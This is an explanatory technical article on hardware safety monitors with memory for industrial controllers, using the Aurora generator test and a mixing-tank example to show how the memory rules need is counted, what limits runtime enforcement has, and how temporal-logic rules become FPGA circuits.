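# Stateful trajectory monitors in simple, independently verifiable hardware

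## Why put a monitor with memory in separate hardware?

A stateful trajectory monitor is a protective device that stands between a controller and the machinery it runs, and allows or blocks each command based partly on what has happened before. The controller, usually a computer, sends commands such as "start the pump" or "open the valve", and an actuator, such as a motor or a valve, turns each command into movement or flow. The easiest limits to put on a controller apply to a single moment, such as a maximum speed of 3,000 revolutions a minute. Such a rule is a *stateless check*, because the present command and readings are enough to decide it.

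Some harm builds up over time. A large electric motor survives one start but may overheat if someone starts it ten times in fifteen minutes, even though the tenth start command is identical to the first. The difference is the *trajectory*, the time-ordered series of commands and physical conditions. To catch the tenth start, a device has to store how many earlier starts there were and how long ago they happened. A device's *state* is all the stored information about the past that can affect its next output, and a *stateful monitor* is a device that uses its state to evaluate each command.

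The basic unit of storage in digital hardware is the flip-flop, a small circuit that holds one binary digit, or state bit, and changes value only when a clock signal ticks. A device with n state bits can be in at most 2 to the power n states, so three bits allow eight states and ten allow 1,024.

Engineers mostly build such monitors with either a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. Ordinary PLCs run factories and waterworks. Makers design safety PLCs for protective functions and have them certified, generally with duplicated circuits and constant self-tests that switch the outputs off when they detect a fault. A safety PLC still runs its maker's software underneath the user's program. An FPGA is a chip full of logic gates and flip-flops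 that a loaded configuration wires together. An engineer can configure one to contain only the monitor, with no operating system, and anyone with the design can count its flip-flops.

Writing the same rules as a few lines inside the controller would be cheaper, but a programming error, careless update or intruder that corrupts the controller can corrupt those lines too. A *hardware sign-off layer* is a separate device that every command must pass before it reaches an actuator. In its simplest form, it is a switch contact wired in series with the controller's own, so current reaches the actuator only when both are closed. A faulty controller cannot force the second contact closed. The separate device can also be far smaller than the controller, which makes it easier to inspect. However, it adds another part that can fail or block a valid command.

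### The Aurora test

In March 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that joins a generator to the grid. The laboratory ran the test, which became known as Aurora, for the US Department of Homeland Security. Waltman's *Aurora*, a short account of files that the department released in 2014, reports that the generator weighed 27 tons and that the test took almost a year to plan and lasted three minutes. The generator's power rating is less certain, though the argument here does not depend on it. *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), from the relay manufacturer GE Multilin, gives 3.8 MVA, while a figure of 2.25 MW also circulates. MVA measures voltage times current and MW measures only the part of that product that does work, but this difference does not usually explain so wide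 a gap.

A generator on the grid turns in step with it. When the breaker opens, the engine keeps pushing but the electrical load has gone, so the machine speeds up and its voltage wave runs ahead of the grid's. If the breaker closes again at that point, the grid wrenches the rotor back towards its own rhythm, and the shaft takes the strain. The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body for the power industry, worked through the arithmetic. In EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) the rate at which the frequency changes after the breaker opens is

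rate = (P_M − P_E) × f / (2 × H × S)

where P_M is the mechanical power going in, P_E the electrical power going out, f the normal frequency, S the machine's rating and H its inertia constant in seconds, a measure of how much energy the spinning mass holds for its size. For an 800 MVA machine that was delivering 400 MW at 60 Hz, with H at 5 seconds, the formula gives 3 Hz per second. The lead over the grid, counted in turns, is half that rate times the square of the time, so it reaches roughly 120 degrees after about half a second. That is the worst angle for torque. According to the generator standard that EPRI quotes, closing there onto a stiff grid may mean rewinding the stationary coils, replacing the rotor, or both.

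Relays protect generators by measuring voltage and current and opening breakers when something is wrong. They are deliberately a little slow. Zeller's *Myth or Reality* (2011) explains that they average their samples and wait before acting, because otherwise every brief disturbance would disconnect the generator from the grid. Nothing prevents a breaker from reclosing until the relays act. Zeller, an engineer at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, estimates that ordinary protection acts and blocks reclosing within about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second at 60 Hz.

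The figure is a rule of thumb, because light machines at full power drift faster than heavy ones at half load, so the gap differs from site to site. In the EPRI example, 15 cycles would bring the machine only about 34 degrees out of step, which is probably tolerable. But an over-frequency relay set at 61.2 Hz would take 0.4 seconds to respond, and by then the machine would be 86 degrees out of step.

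Sources disagree about what the test demonstrated. A synchronism-check relay compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker and blocks closing unless they match in size, frequency and angle, so one might expect it to have stopped the attack. GE Multilin reports that the test ran without this check, on the assumption that an attacker had already disabled it. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, a 2013 article by engineers working on the remedy, contradicts this, reporting that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled no such relays. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), the control-system engineer Joe Weiss repeats the point, citing the person who designed the test. Weiss also co-wrote the Power Magazine article, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Their version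 is at least physically plausible. Zeller points out that someone can open a breaker further out on the grid, and the relay at the generator then measures no difference between the two sides of its own breaker.

Both versions pose a problem for monitor designers. If GE Multilin is right, an intruder who can reach a device can switch off a check inside it. If Weiss is right, every relay worked as its makers intended, and the attack needed only ordinary open and close commands.

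The simplest remedy is to delay reclosing. Zeller describes a time-delay relay in the breaker's closing circuit, and EPRI suggests a delay of about two seconds for its example. The delay gives the generator's over-frequency protection time to take the machine off line, after which closing the distant breaker can't harm it. The delay doesn't bring the generator back into step, since at 3 Hz per second it would gain six whole turns in two seconds. The relay needs no model of the generator or record of past commands, only the time since the breaker opened.

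A delay is a drawback where operators want the line back quickly. An undated paper from GE on reclosing and shaft fatigue reports that a number of utilities already waited ten seconds or more to protect their turbine shafts, and had lost no reliability. Other utilities held that reclosing within a second helped to keep the grid stable. It is also easy to put a delay in the wrong place. If two breakers run in parallel, one can open the circuit and the other close it, so Zeller wants the protection on every breaker that can cut the generator off from the main grid. EPRI concedes that somebody in the substation may defeat all of this protection with a jumper wire.

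Other remedies store different information. Zeller proposes counting the close commands that arrive within a fixed period. A lockout relay holds a breaker open after any trip until someone resets it, and most lockout relays in service are electromechanical, so they can't be reached over a network. EPRI prefers a synchronism check on every breaker that ties the generator to the grid, with the relay's contact in series with the closing circuit. This needs almost no memory, because a measurement in the right place replaces the timer. However, EPRI warns that the relay's permission to close may outlast the matching voltages by 100 to 200 milliseconds, so even this apparently stateless device can briefly hold stale state.

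Both relay makers recommend separate hardware. Zeller recommends a second relay with no communications, its own password and a different location, because an intruder may already control the main one. GE Multilin recommends a stand-alone unit with no network connection, because an attacker who can disable the synchronism check in a relay can presumably disable the frequency protection in the same relay. Both firms sell relays, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who makes the device. The industry was slow to adopt the idea. NERC (2010), the North American grid reliability organisation, issued a recommendation on Aurora and asked for progress reports every six months. Three years later, Power Magazine counted two utilities with a hardware programme, and both programmes were meant to show that the devices would not harm the grid's reliability.

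### A mixing tank and four rules

Aurora is a hazard that one timer can remove. Most plants have several hazards at once, and they call for different kinds of memory. Take a mixing tank with a reagent pump, a heater, a stirrer and a drain. The controller can switch each of them on and off, and a sign-off layer stands between the controller and all four. It enforces these rules:

- Rule A (order): the heater may run only if the stirrer was started and has not stopped since.
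- Rule B (timing): the drain may open only after the heater has been off for 300 seconds.
- Rule C (cumulative): at most 600 mL of reagent may enter in any 60 minutes.
- Rule D (model): unreacted reagent must never hold more heat than the cooling can remove.

Rule A prevents hot spots around the heater. A monitor that receives only the commands has to store whether the stirrer is running, but if the stirrer's shaft had a trustworthy sensor, the monitor could read that instead. Rule B keeps scalding liquid out of the drain and, like the reclosing delay, requires a timer that starts at an event. Rule C requires a record of how much reagent went in and when, because a dose stops counting after an hour.

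Rule D is different because it depends on the amount of unreacted reagent, which no command specifies and no ordinary gauge measures. The monitor has to estimate it from how much reagent was added and how fast it has been reacting at the temperatures recorded since. The rule also compares an amount of heat with a rate of cooling, so someone has to set the length of time over which cooling is counted.

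As an invented example, suppose each millilitre of reagent releases 2 kJ when it reacts, a dose reacts completely within ten minutes at working temperature, and the cooling removes 1 kW, or 600 kJ in ten minutes. Rule D then allows at most 300 mL of unreacted reagent in the tank. In normal running, the tank is warm and the pump delivers 10 mL a minute. Only reagent added in the last ten minutes can still be unreacted, which is at most 100 mL, well below the limit.

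Suppose the controller adds reagent while the tank is cold. The reagent hardly reacts at low temperature (the table treats the reaction as zero), so it accumulates.

| Time | Event | Rules A, B and C | Heat held by unreacted reagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Stirrer on, then pump on at 10 mL a minute | Obeyed | 0 kJ |
| 30 min | Pump still running, 300 mL in the tank | Obeyed | 600 kJ, the limit under Rule D |
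| 60 min | Pump off, 600 mL in the tank | Obeyed: exactly 600 mL in the hour | 1,200 kJ |
| 61 min | Heater on | Obeyed: the stirrer has run throughout | 1,200 kJ, and the reaction starts |

The drain stays shut, so Rule B never applies. The first three rules permit every command in the series, and so would any sensible cap on pump speed. Yet the plant breaks Rule D from just after the thirtieth minute, while the tank is still cold and nothing looks wrong. The breach leads to an accident when the heater warms the contents. An hour's worth of reagent then reacts within ten minutes and gives off heat at 2 kW, twice what the cooling can remove. The excess heat warms the tank further, which speeds up the reaction.

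A designer who had foreseen this could add a good stateless check that forbids the pump to run below working temperature. That would prevent this case but not others. Reagent also collects in a warm tank if the pump runs while the stirrer is off, and Rules A to C allow this because Rule A governs only the heater. If the stirrer starts an hour later, all of that reagent mixes in at once. The designer can add a check for this case too, and for any others someone thinks of. A single rule based on an estimate of the unreacted reagent covers both the cold tank and the unstirred one, provided the estimate is right.

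That proviso makes the monitor harder to verify. The monitor has to store and update the estimate, which takes perhaps a few dozen state bits, and the estimate's accuracy depends on chemistry and sensor readings as well as logic. A monitor with 20 state bits has about a million states, and an engineer with a test bench can put it into every reachable state and check what it does. With 64 bits, the count can be as high as 18 billion billion. Testing that many at a million states a second would take more than half a million years, even with only one input tried in each state. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover what testing cannot, but somebody then has to check the proof and the tools behind it, and some regulators will call a device simple only if it can be tested in full. The designer of the tank's monitor therefore has to decide whether to include Rule D. The rule lets the monitor stop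 the pump at the thirtieth minute, but it gives an outsider much more to check before relying on the device. Without the rule, the device is easy to verify but will pass every command in the table.

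## How much memory does each kind of rule need?

The memory a rule needs depends on how many different histories the monitor has to distinguish. Two histories can share a state if every later series of commands would get the same verdicts after either one; otherwise they need different states. If this sorts all possible histories into m groups, the monitor needs log₂ m bits, rounded up to a whole number.

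To check Rule A of the mixing tank, a monitor only needs to remember whether the stirrer has started and not stopped since, even after a whole day of pumping, heating and draining. This sorts all possible histories into two groups, so one bit of memory is enough, though other rules need far more.

| Kind of memory | Bits needed (rounded up) | Example | Bits in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The pump never exceeds 10 mL a minute | 0 |
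| k separate flags | k | Rule A: heat only while the stirrer runs | 1 |
| State machine with m states | log₂ m | A batch goes through fill, stir, heat, cool and drain in that order | 3 |
| Timer of T ticks | log₂ (T + 1) | Rule B: 300 seconds between heating and draining | 9 |
| Counter up to K | log₂ (K + 1) | At most ten motor starts between inspections | 4 |
| Sliding window of N samples, b bits each | N × b | Rule C: at most 600 mL in any 60 minutes | 28,800 |
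| Unbounded count | No fixed number | Over the plant's whole life, never more drainings than fillings | Unlimited |

A finite-state machine moves between a fixed list of states according to its inputs. It can track five batch phases with three bits. An engineer could instead give each phase its own flag, which would take five bits and allow 32 patterns, 27 of which should never occur.

No finite amount of memory is enough for the rule in the last row, because it has infinitely many groups. A surplus of 100 fillings permits 100 drainings and a surplus of 101 permits one more, so every possible surplus needs its own state. This matters less in practice, since a 32-bit counter that goes up once a second takes 136 years to overflow.

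### Flags, timers and rules about the future

Rule A is easy to write in past-time temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what has happened so far. Its main operator is "since". The statement "Q since P" is true now if P is true now, or if Q is true now and the whole statement was true one step ago. For Rule A, P means that the stirrer starts and Q means that it hasn't stopped. The monitor can work out the new answer from the current inputs and the previous answer, so it only has to store one bit. One bit is also enough for "once" and for "at the previous step". An untimed past-time rule therefore needs at most one bit per temporal operator, however long the history, and each bit translates fairly directly into a flip-flop.

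Rules about the future can need much more memory. Suppose every recipe on the plant has a ten-bit code, and the controller must at some point send the code that will appear later at the final sign-off. Written about the future, the rule is short because it takes only ten comparisons, one for each bit. But any code could appear at sign-off, so the monitor has to store whether each of the 1,024 possible codes has been sent. This takes 1,024 bits, and each extra bit in the code doubles that number. In the worst case, the number of bits grows exponentially with the length of the rule, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits. A past-time version of the rule would have to list all 1,024 codes, so a reader could at least see how much memory it needs.

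Rule B needs a timer. At one tick a second, it has to distinguish 301 values, from 0 to 300, and nine bits allow 512. The timer can stop at its maximum, because the drain may open however much longer the heater stays off. If the heater goes off between two ticks, the 300th tick may arrive after only slightly more than 299 seconds, so a careful designer counts to 301. The monitor may also need a value that means "heater still on". Nine bits are enough for both additions. Timing a whole day at one tick a second takes only 17 bits.

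### Sliding windows

Rule C needs so much more memory because each dose has to expire at its own time. A simple case is a monitor that counts events in the last N steps, with at most one event per step. If events stop, the count falls by one whenever an old event leaves the window, so the times of these drops show exactly when each event happened. Any two patterns of events therefore eventually produce different counts, so the monitor needs a different state for each pattern. There are 2 to the power N patterns, so an exact count needs N bits, whatever the circuit design.

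In Rule C, the monitor records an amount each second instead of a yes or no. If a flow meter measures in hundredths of a millilitre, eight bits can record up to 2.55 mL in a second, and an hour of samples takes 3,600 × 8 = 28,800 bits. The monitor never lets more than 600 mL through, which rules out some patterns, but distinguishing the rest still takes about 20,000 bits. A circuit that packed the samples that tightly would be harder to check than one that stored them as a plain list.

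A designer can save memory by measuring more coarsely. If the monitor counts whole millilitres, it can store the arrival time of each of the last 600 millilitres and admit the next one only when the oldest timestamp is more than an hour old. Each timestamp takes 12 bits, so the list takes 7,200 bits. This method saves the most memory when the limit is small. A rule that allows three motor starts in 15 minutes needs three ten-bit timestamps, or 30 bits, instead of one bit for each of 900 seconds.

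Approximate counting can need even less memory. In 2002, Datar, Gionis, Indyk and Motwani showed that a count with relative error ε needs on the order of (1/ε) log² N bits, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method groups events into buckets and stores each bucket's size and the time of its latest event. Recent events are in small buckets, and older buckets merge in pairs into larger ones. Only the oldest bucket can straddle the edge of the window, so the count is uncertain only for that bucket.

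For an hour of one-second steps and an error of 10%, the formula gives roughly 1,400 bits before the constant factor, against 3,600 for an exact count, a saving hardly worth the extra logic. For a year, it gives about 6,200 bits against 31.5 million. A safety limit also has to allow for the error. If the reading may be up to 10% above or below the true reagent total, the monitor has to stop the pump at a reading of 540 mL to be sure the total stays under 600 mL, and the true total might then be only 491 mL.

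The tank's designer has a simpler option, which is to keep seven ten-minute totals of ten bits each. That comes to 70 bits, plus a ten-bit timer to mark off the ten minutes. Six totals cover the last six completed blocks and one covers the block in progress. Together they span between 60 and 70 minutes, so their sum is never less than the true total for the hour. (With six totals instead of seven, some doses would drop out too early.)

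Saving this memory also makes the monitor stricter than the exact rule. A pump that runs steadily at 10 mL a minute always obeys the exact rule, but the seven-total monitor stops it for ten minutes in every seventy. The method uses less memory than the bound of Datar and his colleagues because it doesn't guarantee a small relative error. If 600 mL goes in within one minute at the start of a block, the monitor still shows 600 mL five minutes after the whole dose has left the true window. The method does guarantee that no dose expires early or more than ten minutes late.

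### What watching and stopping can enforce

Even with enough memory, a monitor can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He modelled them as security automata, which have a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of possible inputs, and transitions that give the next state for each input. If the present state has no transition for the next step, the mechanism halts the system. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so it needs one bit of memory, as Rule A does. The "file read" state has no transition for sending.

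Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The proof rests on what the mechanism can see:

- It sees only one run of the system, so the rule must judge each run separately, without comparing it with runs that might have happened instead.
- It can't see the future, so once a history has broken the rule, nothing that comes later may repair it.
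- It has to act at some definite moment, so every violation must show up after a finite time.

A rule that somebody must eventually drain the tank fails the last test, because a full tank today proves nothing about tomorrow.

The mechanism also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A breach occurs at a definite moment, but halting the system can't prevent it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it, because halting the system stops the count. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. For a plant, the useful refinement is separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

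Rule B passes this test because the monitor can keep the drain closed until 300 seconds have passed. The rule "The drain must open within 300 seconds of an alarm" fails it unless the monitor can issue its own commands. Rule D is awkward because a monitor can block more reagent but can't stop a reaction that has already begun, so it has to act while the tank is still cold.

Schneider's result also justifies the seven-total version of Rule C. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original, because forbidding extra histories never permits a bad one. At the extreme, a rule that permits nothing would satisfy every safety property but make the plant useless. In a physical plant, the argument also holds only if refusing an action is harmless, and refusing to start a cooling pump may cause harm.

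Schneider noted that some safety properties need unlimited storage, such as a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, but he saw no reason to expect real policies to need more than a modest amount. He was writing about computer security, where many rules concern who may open which file. But Rule C, an ordinary industrial limit, needs 28,800 bits in its exact form.

### Rules that no finite observation can settle

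For some rules, no amount of memory lets a monitor reach a verdict. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a finite history definitive if no continuation can change the verdict. Their example of a rule with no definitive history is that every request must eventually be acknowledged. After any finite history, the system breaks this rule if only requests follow for ever, and obeys it if only acknowledgements do.

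If a rule has a deadline, a monitor can usually reach a verdict in finite time. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event that must happen between 5 and 8 time units after the start. The monitor can report success when the event arrives in that interval, or failure once the eighth unit has passed without it. In a more complicated example, every event b between times 1 and 3 requires an event c between 2 and 5 units later. The monitor can reach a verdict at most 5 units after the last such b. If the rule applies forever, as in "every request gets a grant within 5 units", a monitor can report a breach, which is all a safety device needs, but it can never certify that there will be none.

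A rule can mention a time and still have no deadline. One example is "whenever the heater goes off, the drain must open at some point more than 300 seconds later". Opening the drain sooner neither breaks nor satisfies this rule. After any wait the drain may still open later, and after any opening the heater may run and go off again, so no finite observation can settle whether the rule holds.

Amara and colleagues give a general test for rules written in metric temporal logic, a standard language for timed rules. Its main operator is "until", which can be used to build "eventually", and negating "eventually" gives "never". A single event can confirm an "eventually" without a deadline or refute a "never". So a monitor can detect every violation of a rule if each "until" without a deadline lies under an odd number of negations, and can confirm every case of obedience if each lies under an even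 number. The request rule meets neither condition. "Every request" amounts to "never a request without…", which puts its "until" under one negation, and the "eventually" inside it lies under two.

The timed results assume that time keeps moving. Amara and colleagues exclude series in which each delay is half the one before, because the clock would never pass a certain moment, which doesn't happen in real systems. A hardware monitor can come close if its clock stops, because then no deadline expires and a missing event never counts as late.

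Two rules that a monitor can sometimes settle can also combine into one that it can never settle. Amjad and colleagues define a weak kind of monitorability, which requires only that at least one finite history settles the rule. For the tank, suppose one rule is "either the stirrer starts again and again for ever, or the second command is for the pump", and another is "either the stirrer starts again and again for ever, or the second command is not for the pump". If the second command is for the pump, it satisfies the first rule at once, and if it isn't, it satisfies the second. But no command can do both, so a plant that must obey both rules has to start the stirrer again and again for ever, which no finite history can confirm or refute. Safety properties don't have this problem, since a finite history that breaks either rule also breaks the pair.

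### Discarding order or old history

Since exact histories take a lot of memory, researchers have asked which rules a monitor can still enforce when it stores less. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that store which events have occurred but not their order, which takes one bit per kind of event. He proved that these monitors can't enforce some rules that a full history can, using a rule that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their prefixes. The monitor stores the same set after *ba* as after *ab*, so it must give the same verdict on any given next event. If it permits both legal sequences, it must also permit *abdc* and *bacd*, which the rule forbids.

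Many practical security rules survive the loss:

- Under a Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open those of a competitor.
- Under a low-water-mark policy, a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer write to more trustworthy files.
- One-out-of-k authorisation sorts a program into a class, such as browser or editor, by what it has done so far, and then holds it to that class.
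- An assured pipeline makes data pass through processing steps in a fixed order. The set is enough here because each step happens at most once, so the steps already taken reveal which came last.

A monitor that stores only the set of past events can't enforce Rule A. After the stirrer starts and stops, the set contains "start" and "stop". After it starts, stops and starts again, the set is the same, but now the heater may run. The monitor must therefore either block legitimate heating or permit heating without stirring. Fong also considered monitors that can erase entries. Such a monitor can enforce Rule A by erasing "start" whenever the stirrer stops. It then needs to store only whether "start" is in the set, which is the single bit from the table.

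Erasing doesn't recover everything. With two kinds of event, the stored set can take only four values, but there are eight possible series of length three. At least two of these series must end with the same set, and one can write a rule that treats them differently. Fong also points out that the choice of events matters. If each event includes its position in the series, a set of events contains as much information as the full history but no longer saves memory.

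A monitor can also save memory by discarding old history. *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints* (Tawbi, Debbabi and Talhi, 2008) studies this with bounded-history automata, whose stored history has a fixed maximum length. The study also involves locally testable properties, which depend only on which short runs of consecutive events occur. One such rule is "Never open the drain immediately after switching off the heater". To enforce it, the monitor needs to remember only the previous command.

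The simplest design of this type is a buffer that holds the last k commands, and it can't enforce Rule A at any size. After the stirrer starts, k pump commands push the start out of the buffer, and its contents are then the same as if the stirrer had never started. The tank has eight possible commands, on and off for each of four devices, so each command takes three bits. A buffer of 20 commands would use 60 bits and still fail to enforce a rule that one well-chosen bit can enforce. A record of recent commands may help an investigator after an accident, but for enforcement it is better to derive each bit from the rule.

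### Several rules in one device

A sign-off layer with several rules refuses a command if any rule forbids it. Schneider shows that watch-and-stop monitors combine in this way, and he recommends writing a large policy as a collection of small ones, partly because that makes it easier to understand. When monitors combine, their bits add up and their state counts multiply, because each state of one monitor can occur alongside each state of another.

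Rule A needs one bit and Rule B needs nine, for a total of ten bits, or 1,024 states, which a test bench can cover almost instantly. The seven-total version of Rule C adds 80 bits, including its timer, which brings the device to 90 bits and about 10 to the power 27 possible states. With the exact version of Rule C instead, the device has 28,810 bits before any bookkeeping, and the number of possible states is 8,673 digits long.

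Some of those states can't occur, because in the seven-total version the totals never add up to more than 600 mL. That leaves at most 3.5 billion billion combinations for Rule C and its timer, which is still far too many to test one by one.

If each rule has its own circuit and the circuits share no storage, an engineer can test each rule separately instead of testing every combination of their states. For Rule A's two states and Rule B's 512, that means 514 cases instead of 1,024, before counting the different inputs in each state. The saving grows with every added rule.

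The rules are hard to separate completely, though, because each rule's memory should change only when a command gets through. Fong's monitors record only events that they have granted. If another rule refused a command to start the stirrer but Rule A's bit switched on anyway, the monitor could let the heater run in an unstirred tank. To prevent this, every circuit needs the joint verdict of all the rules as an extra input, and the separate tests have to cover both values of that input in every state.

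## How is a rule about order or timing turned into a circuit?

Rule A of the mixing tank, which lets the heater run only while the stirrer is running, takes two logic gates and one flip-flop. In past-time temporal logic the rule reads

heater runs → (¬stop S start)

The arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". "Start" and "stop" are true on any clock tick when the sign-off layer passes that command to the stirrer.

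The value of a "since" formula depends only on the present inputs and its own value one step ago. Writing s for the value of the formula in Rule A, this gives

s(now) = start OR (NOT stop AND s(one tick ago))

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is. The circuit uses one of each, plus an inverter if the incoming wire carries "stop" rather than "not stop". The flip-flop holds s from one tick to the next. A second AND gate combines s with the heater command, so current reaches the heater only when both are 1. The flip-flop starts at 0, so the heater can't turn on until the stirrer has first started.

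The formula has a flaw that is easy to miss on paper. If start and stop arrive on the same tick, s becomes 1, because a start now is enough whatever else is happening. A cautious designer wants the stop to win, and can get this by swapping the two gates:

s(now) = NOT stop AND (start OR s(one tick ago))

Electricians have long used relays to build the same logic for starting and stopping motors. The logic requires nothing extra, but someone has to notice that the rule needs it.

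### A counter for Rule B

Rule B keeps the drain shut until the heater has been off for 300 seconds. In metric temporal logic, the rule reads

drain opens → ¬(true S[0,300] heater on)

The part in brackets means that the heater was on at some tick between 0 and 300 ticks ago. A literal circuit would store the heater's last 300 readings in a shift register, a row of flip-flops in which every bit moves one place at each tick. Only the most recent "on" matters here, so a counter can replace the register. The counter resets to 0 whenever the heater is on, and otherwise goes up by one per tick until it reaches 301. The extra tick covers a heater that went off between two ticks.

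| Tick (seconds) | Heater | Counter | Command to open the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | 0 | Refused |
| 1 | Off | 1 | Refused |
| 2 | Off | 2 | Refused |
| 3 | On | 0 | Refused |
| 4 | Off | 1 | Refused |
| 303 | Off | 300 | Refused |
| 304 | Off | 301 | Allowed |
| 305 | Off | 301 | Allowed |
| 306 | On | 0 | Refused |

Engineers call this a saturating counter because it stays at its maximum. An ordinary nine-bit counter would roll over from 511 to 0 and needlessly lock the drain for another five minutes. The circuit consists of nine flip-flops, an adder that adds one, a comparator that detects 301 and a reset line from the heater. If the counter starts at 0 when the power comes on, the monitor treats the heater as if it had just gone off, which is the safe assumption.

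### Larger rules follow the syntax tree

*Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems* (Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer, 2013) gives the example of a system that may leave its idle mode only if it received a signal in the past 50 clock cycles. This rule can be drawn as a syntax tree with "implies" at the top, one branch for "the idle mode has just ended", another for "a signal arrived within the last 50 cycles", and the raw inputs at the bottom.

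The engineer builds one block for each operator and wires its output to the block above it. Detecting the end of idle mode requires one flip-flop, which stores the previous value of "idle" for comparison with the current one. The 50-cycle condition requires a six-bit saturating counter, and "implies" requires only gates. The monitor therefore has seven flip-flops, and an inspector can match each one to a phrase in the rule.

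The inputs at the bottom can also be comparisons between measurements. To compute these, Reinbacher and colleagues built a circuit that multiplies two values by powers of two, adds or subtracts them, and compares the result with a constant. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only shifts its digits, so the circuit needs no multiplier. On a low-end Altera Cyclone IV FPGA, it uses 290 logic elements (the chip's basic cells), or 0.25% of the total, and runs at up to 128 MHz.

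Signal temporal logic expresses rules of this kind about analogue values. Its smallest statements are comparisons, such as "the temperature is above 60 °C", and its timed operators work on the true-or-false results. Jakšić and colleagues translated the logic into FPGA monitors in 2015. *Runtime Verification on FPGAs with LTLf Specifications* (Tracy, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) explains that these monitors consist of "temporal testers", blocks that output a signal when a specification has been satisfied.

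The same review mentions a compiler by Baumeister and colleagues that turns RTLola into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. An RTLola specification is a set of equations between streams, or series of values over time. For example, a running total equals its previous value plus the latest dose. A register stores the previous value and an adder adds the dose, so the circuit has the same loop as the one for "since", with numbers in place of truth values. RTLola suits cumulative limits such as Rule C better than temporal logic does, but each register needs enough bits to hold its number.

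### Shift registers, timestamps or counters

Rule B needs little hardware because its window reaches up to the present. Another rule might instead require "φ since ψ" with ψ between 3 and 9 ticks ago. The engineer can write out every case: ψ three ticks ago and φ ever since, or ψ four ticks ago and φ ever since, and so on up to nine. Reinbacher and colleagues show the resulting circuit, which has shift registers of nine and eight flip-flops, 15 AND gates and six OR gates.

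This method needs 3b − 2a gates and 2b − 1 flip-flops for a window from a to b ticks ago. A window from 5 to 1,500 ticks ago needs 4,490 gates and 2,999 flip-flops. The circuit has a chain of AND gates that gets longer as b grows, and the clock has to run slowly enough for a signal to pass through the whole chain between ticks.

Reinbacher and colleagues' circuit instead stores a list of the start and end times of each stretch during which ψ was false. The timed formula is false if one of these stretches covers the whole window. If φ fails, earlier occurrences of ψ no longer count, so the circuit replaces the list with a single stretch that reaches back to the beginning.

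One of their simulations used a window of 5 to 10 ticks. At tick 84, φ and ψ were both false, so the list shrank to one stretch that began at tick 0 and had no end yet. At tick 92, the rule required a ψ between ticks 82 and 87. The stretch covered all of those ticks, so the circuit reported a violation.

The list stays short because the circuit discards stretches that are too brief to cover the window or that ended too long ago. The number of stretches never exceeds (2b − a + 2) / (b − a + 2). With 52-bit timestamps, which last over 140 years at a million ticks a second, the two methods compare as follows:

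| When ψ must have occurred | Flip-flops in shift registers | Most bits in the timestamp list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 ticks ago | 599 | 104 |
| 5 to 1,500 ticks ago | 2,999 | 208 |
| Exactly 1,500 ticks ago | 2,999 | 78,104 |

Timestamps work poorly in the last row because even a single tick without ψ can determine the verdict, so the circuit must keep each timestamp until it is too old to matter.

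Counters are a third option. The window from 5 to 1,500 ticks needs four 11-bit counters, or 44 bits in all, by a formula that Reinbacher and colleagues quote from Divakaran and others. Reinbacher and colleagues still preferred timestamps, because every counter changes at every tick and so has to be built from flip-flops, while timestamps can stay unchanged in the memory blocks that FPGAs have in abundance. That is a good reason if logic is scarce, but a designer whose main concern is the number of state bits to verify might well choose counters.

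Even when a rule needs a shift register, the circuit can avoid a long chain of gates. Todman and colleagues reduced the computation for N time steps from the order of N to the order of log N. Repeated doubling can achieve such a saving. One AND gate combines the present reading with the previous one, which covers two ticks. A second gate combines that result with its own value from two ticks earlier, which covers four. Eight gates cover 256 ticks, and a ninth extends this to 300 by combining the result with its own value from 44 ticks earlier. A plain chain would need 299 gates to cover the same 300 ticks.

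The delays between the gates still need 299 flip-flops, so doubling reduces logic and time but not memory. For Rule B, the nine-bit counter is still far better. Doubling is more useful for values that a counter can't compute, such as the highest temperature in the last 300 readings. In that case, a circuit that picks the larger of two numbers replaces each gate.

### One state machine for the whole rule

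The engineer can also convert the whole rule into a finite-state machine before designing any gates. Tracy and colleagues start from a formula in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite histories, and their monitor reports at every step whether the history so far satisfies the formula. A program called MONA produces the smallest machine for the rule that is deterministic, meaning it is in exactly one state at a time. A nondeterministic machine can have several states active at once, which sometimes makes it exponentially smaller. Tracy and colleagues obtain a nondeterministic machine by giving MONA the rule reversed in time and then reversing every transition in the result.

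Each machine was put on the chip in two ways. In an explicit design, every state has its own flip-flop and its own logic for recognising inputs. In a symbolic design, a single block of logic computes the next state from the current state and the inputs. For a deterministic machine, the symbolic design can store the state as a binary number. Rule B's counter has 302 possible values, so it would need 302 flip-flops in the explicit design and nine in the symbolic one.

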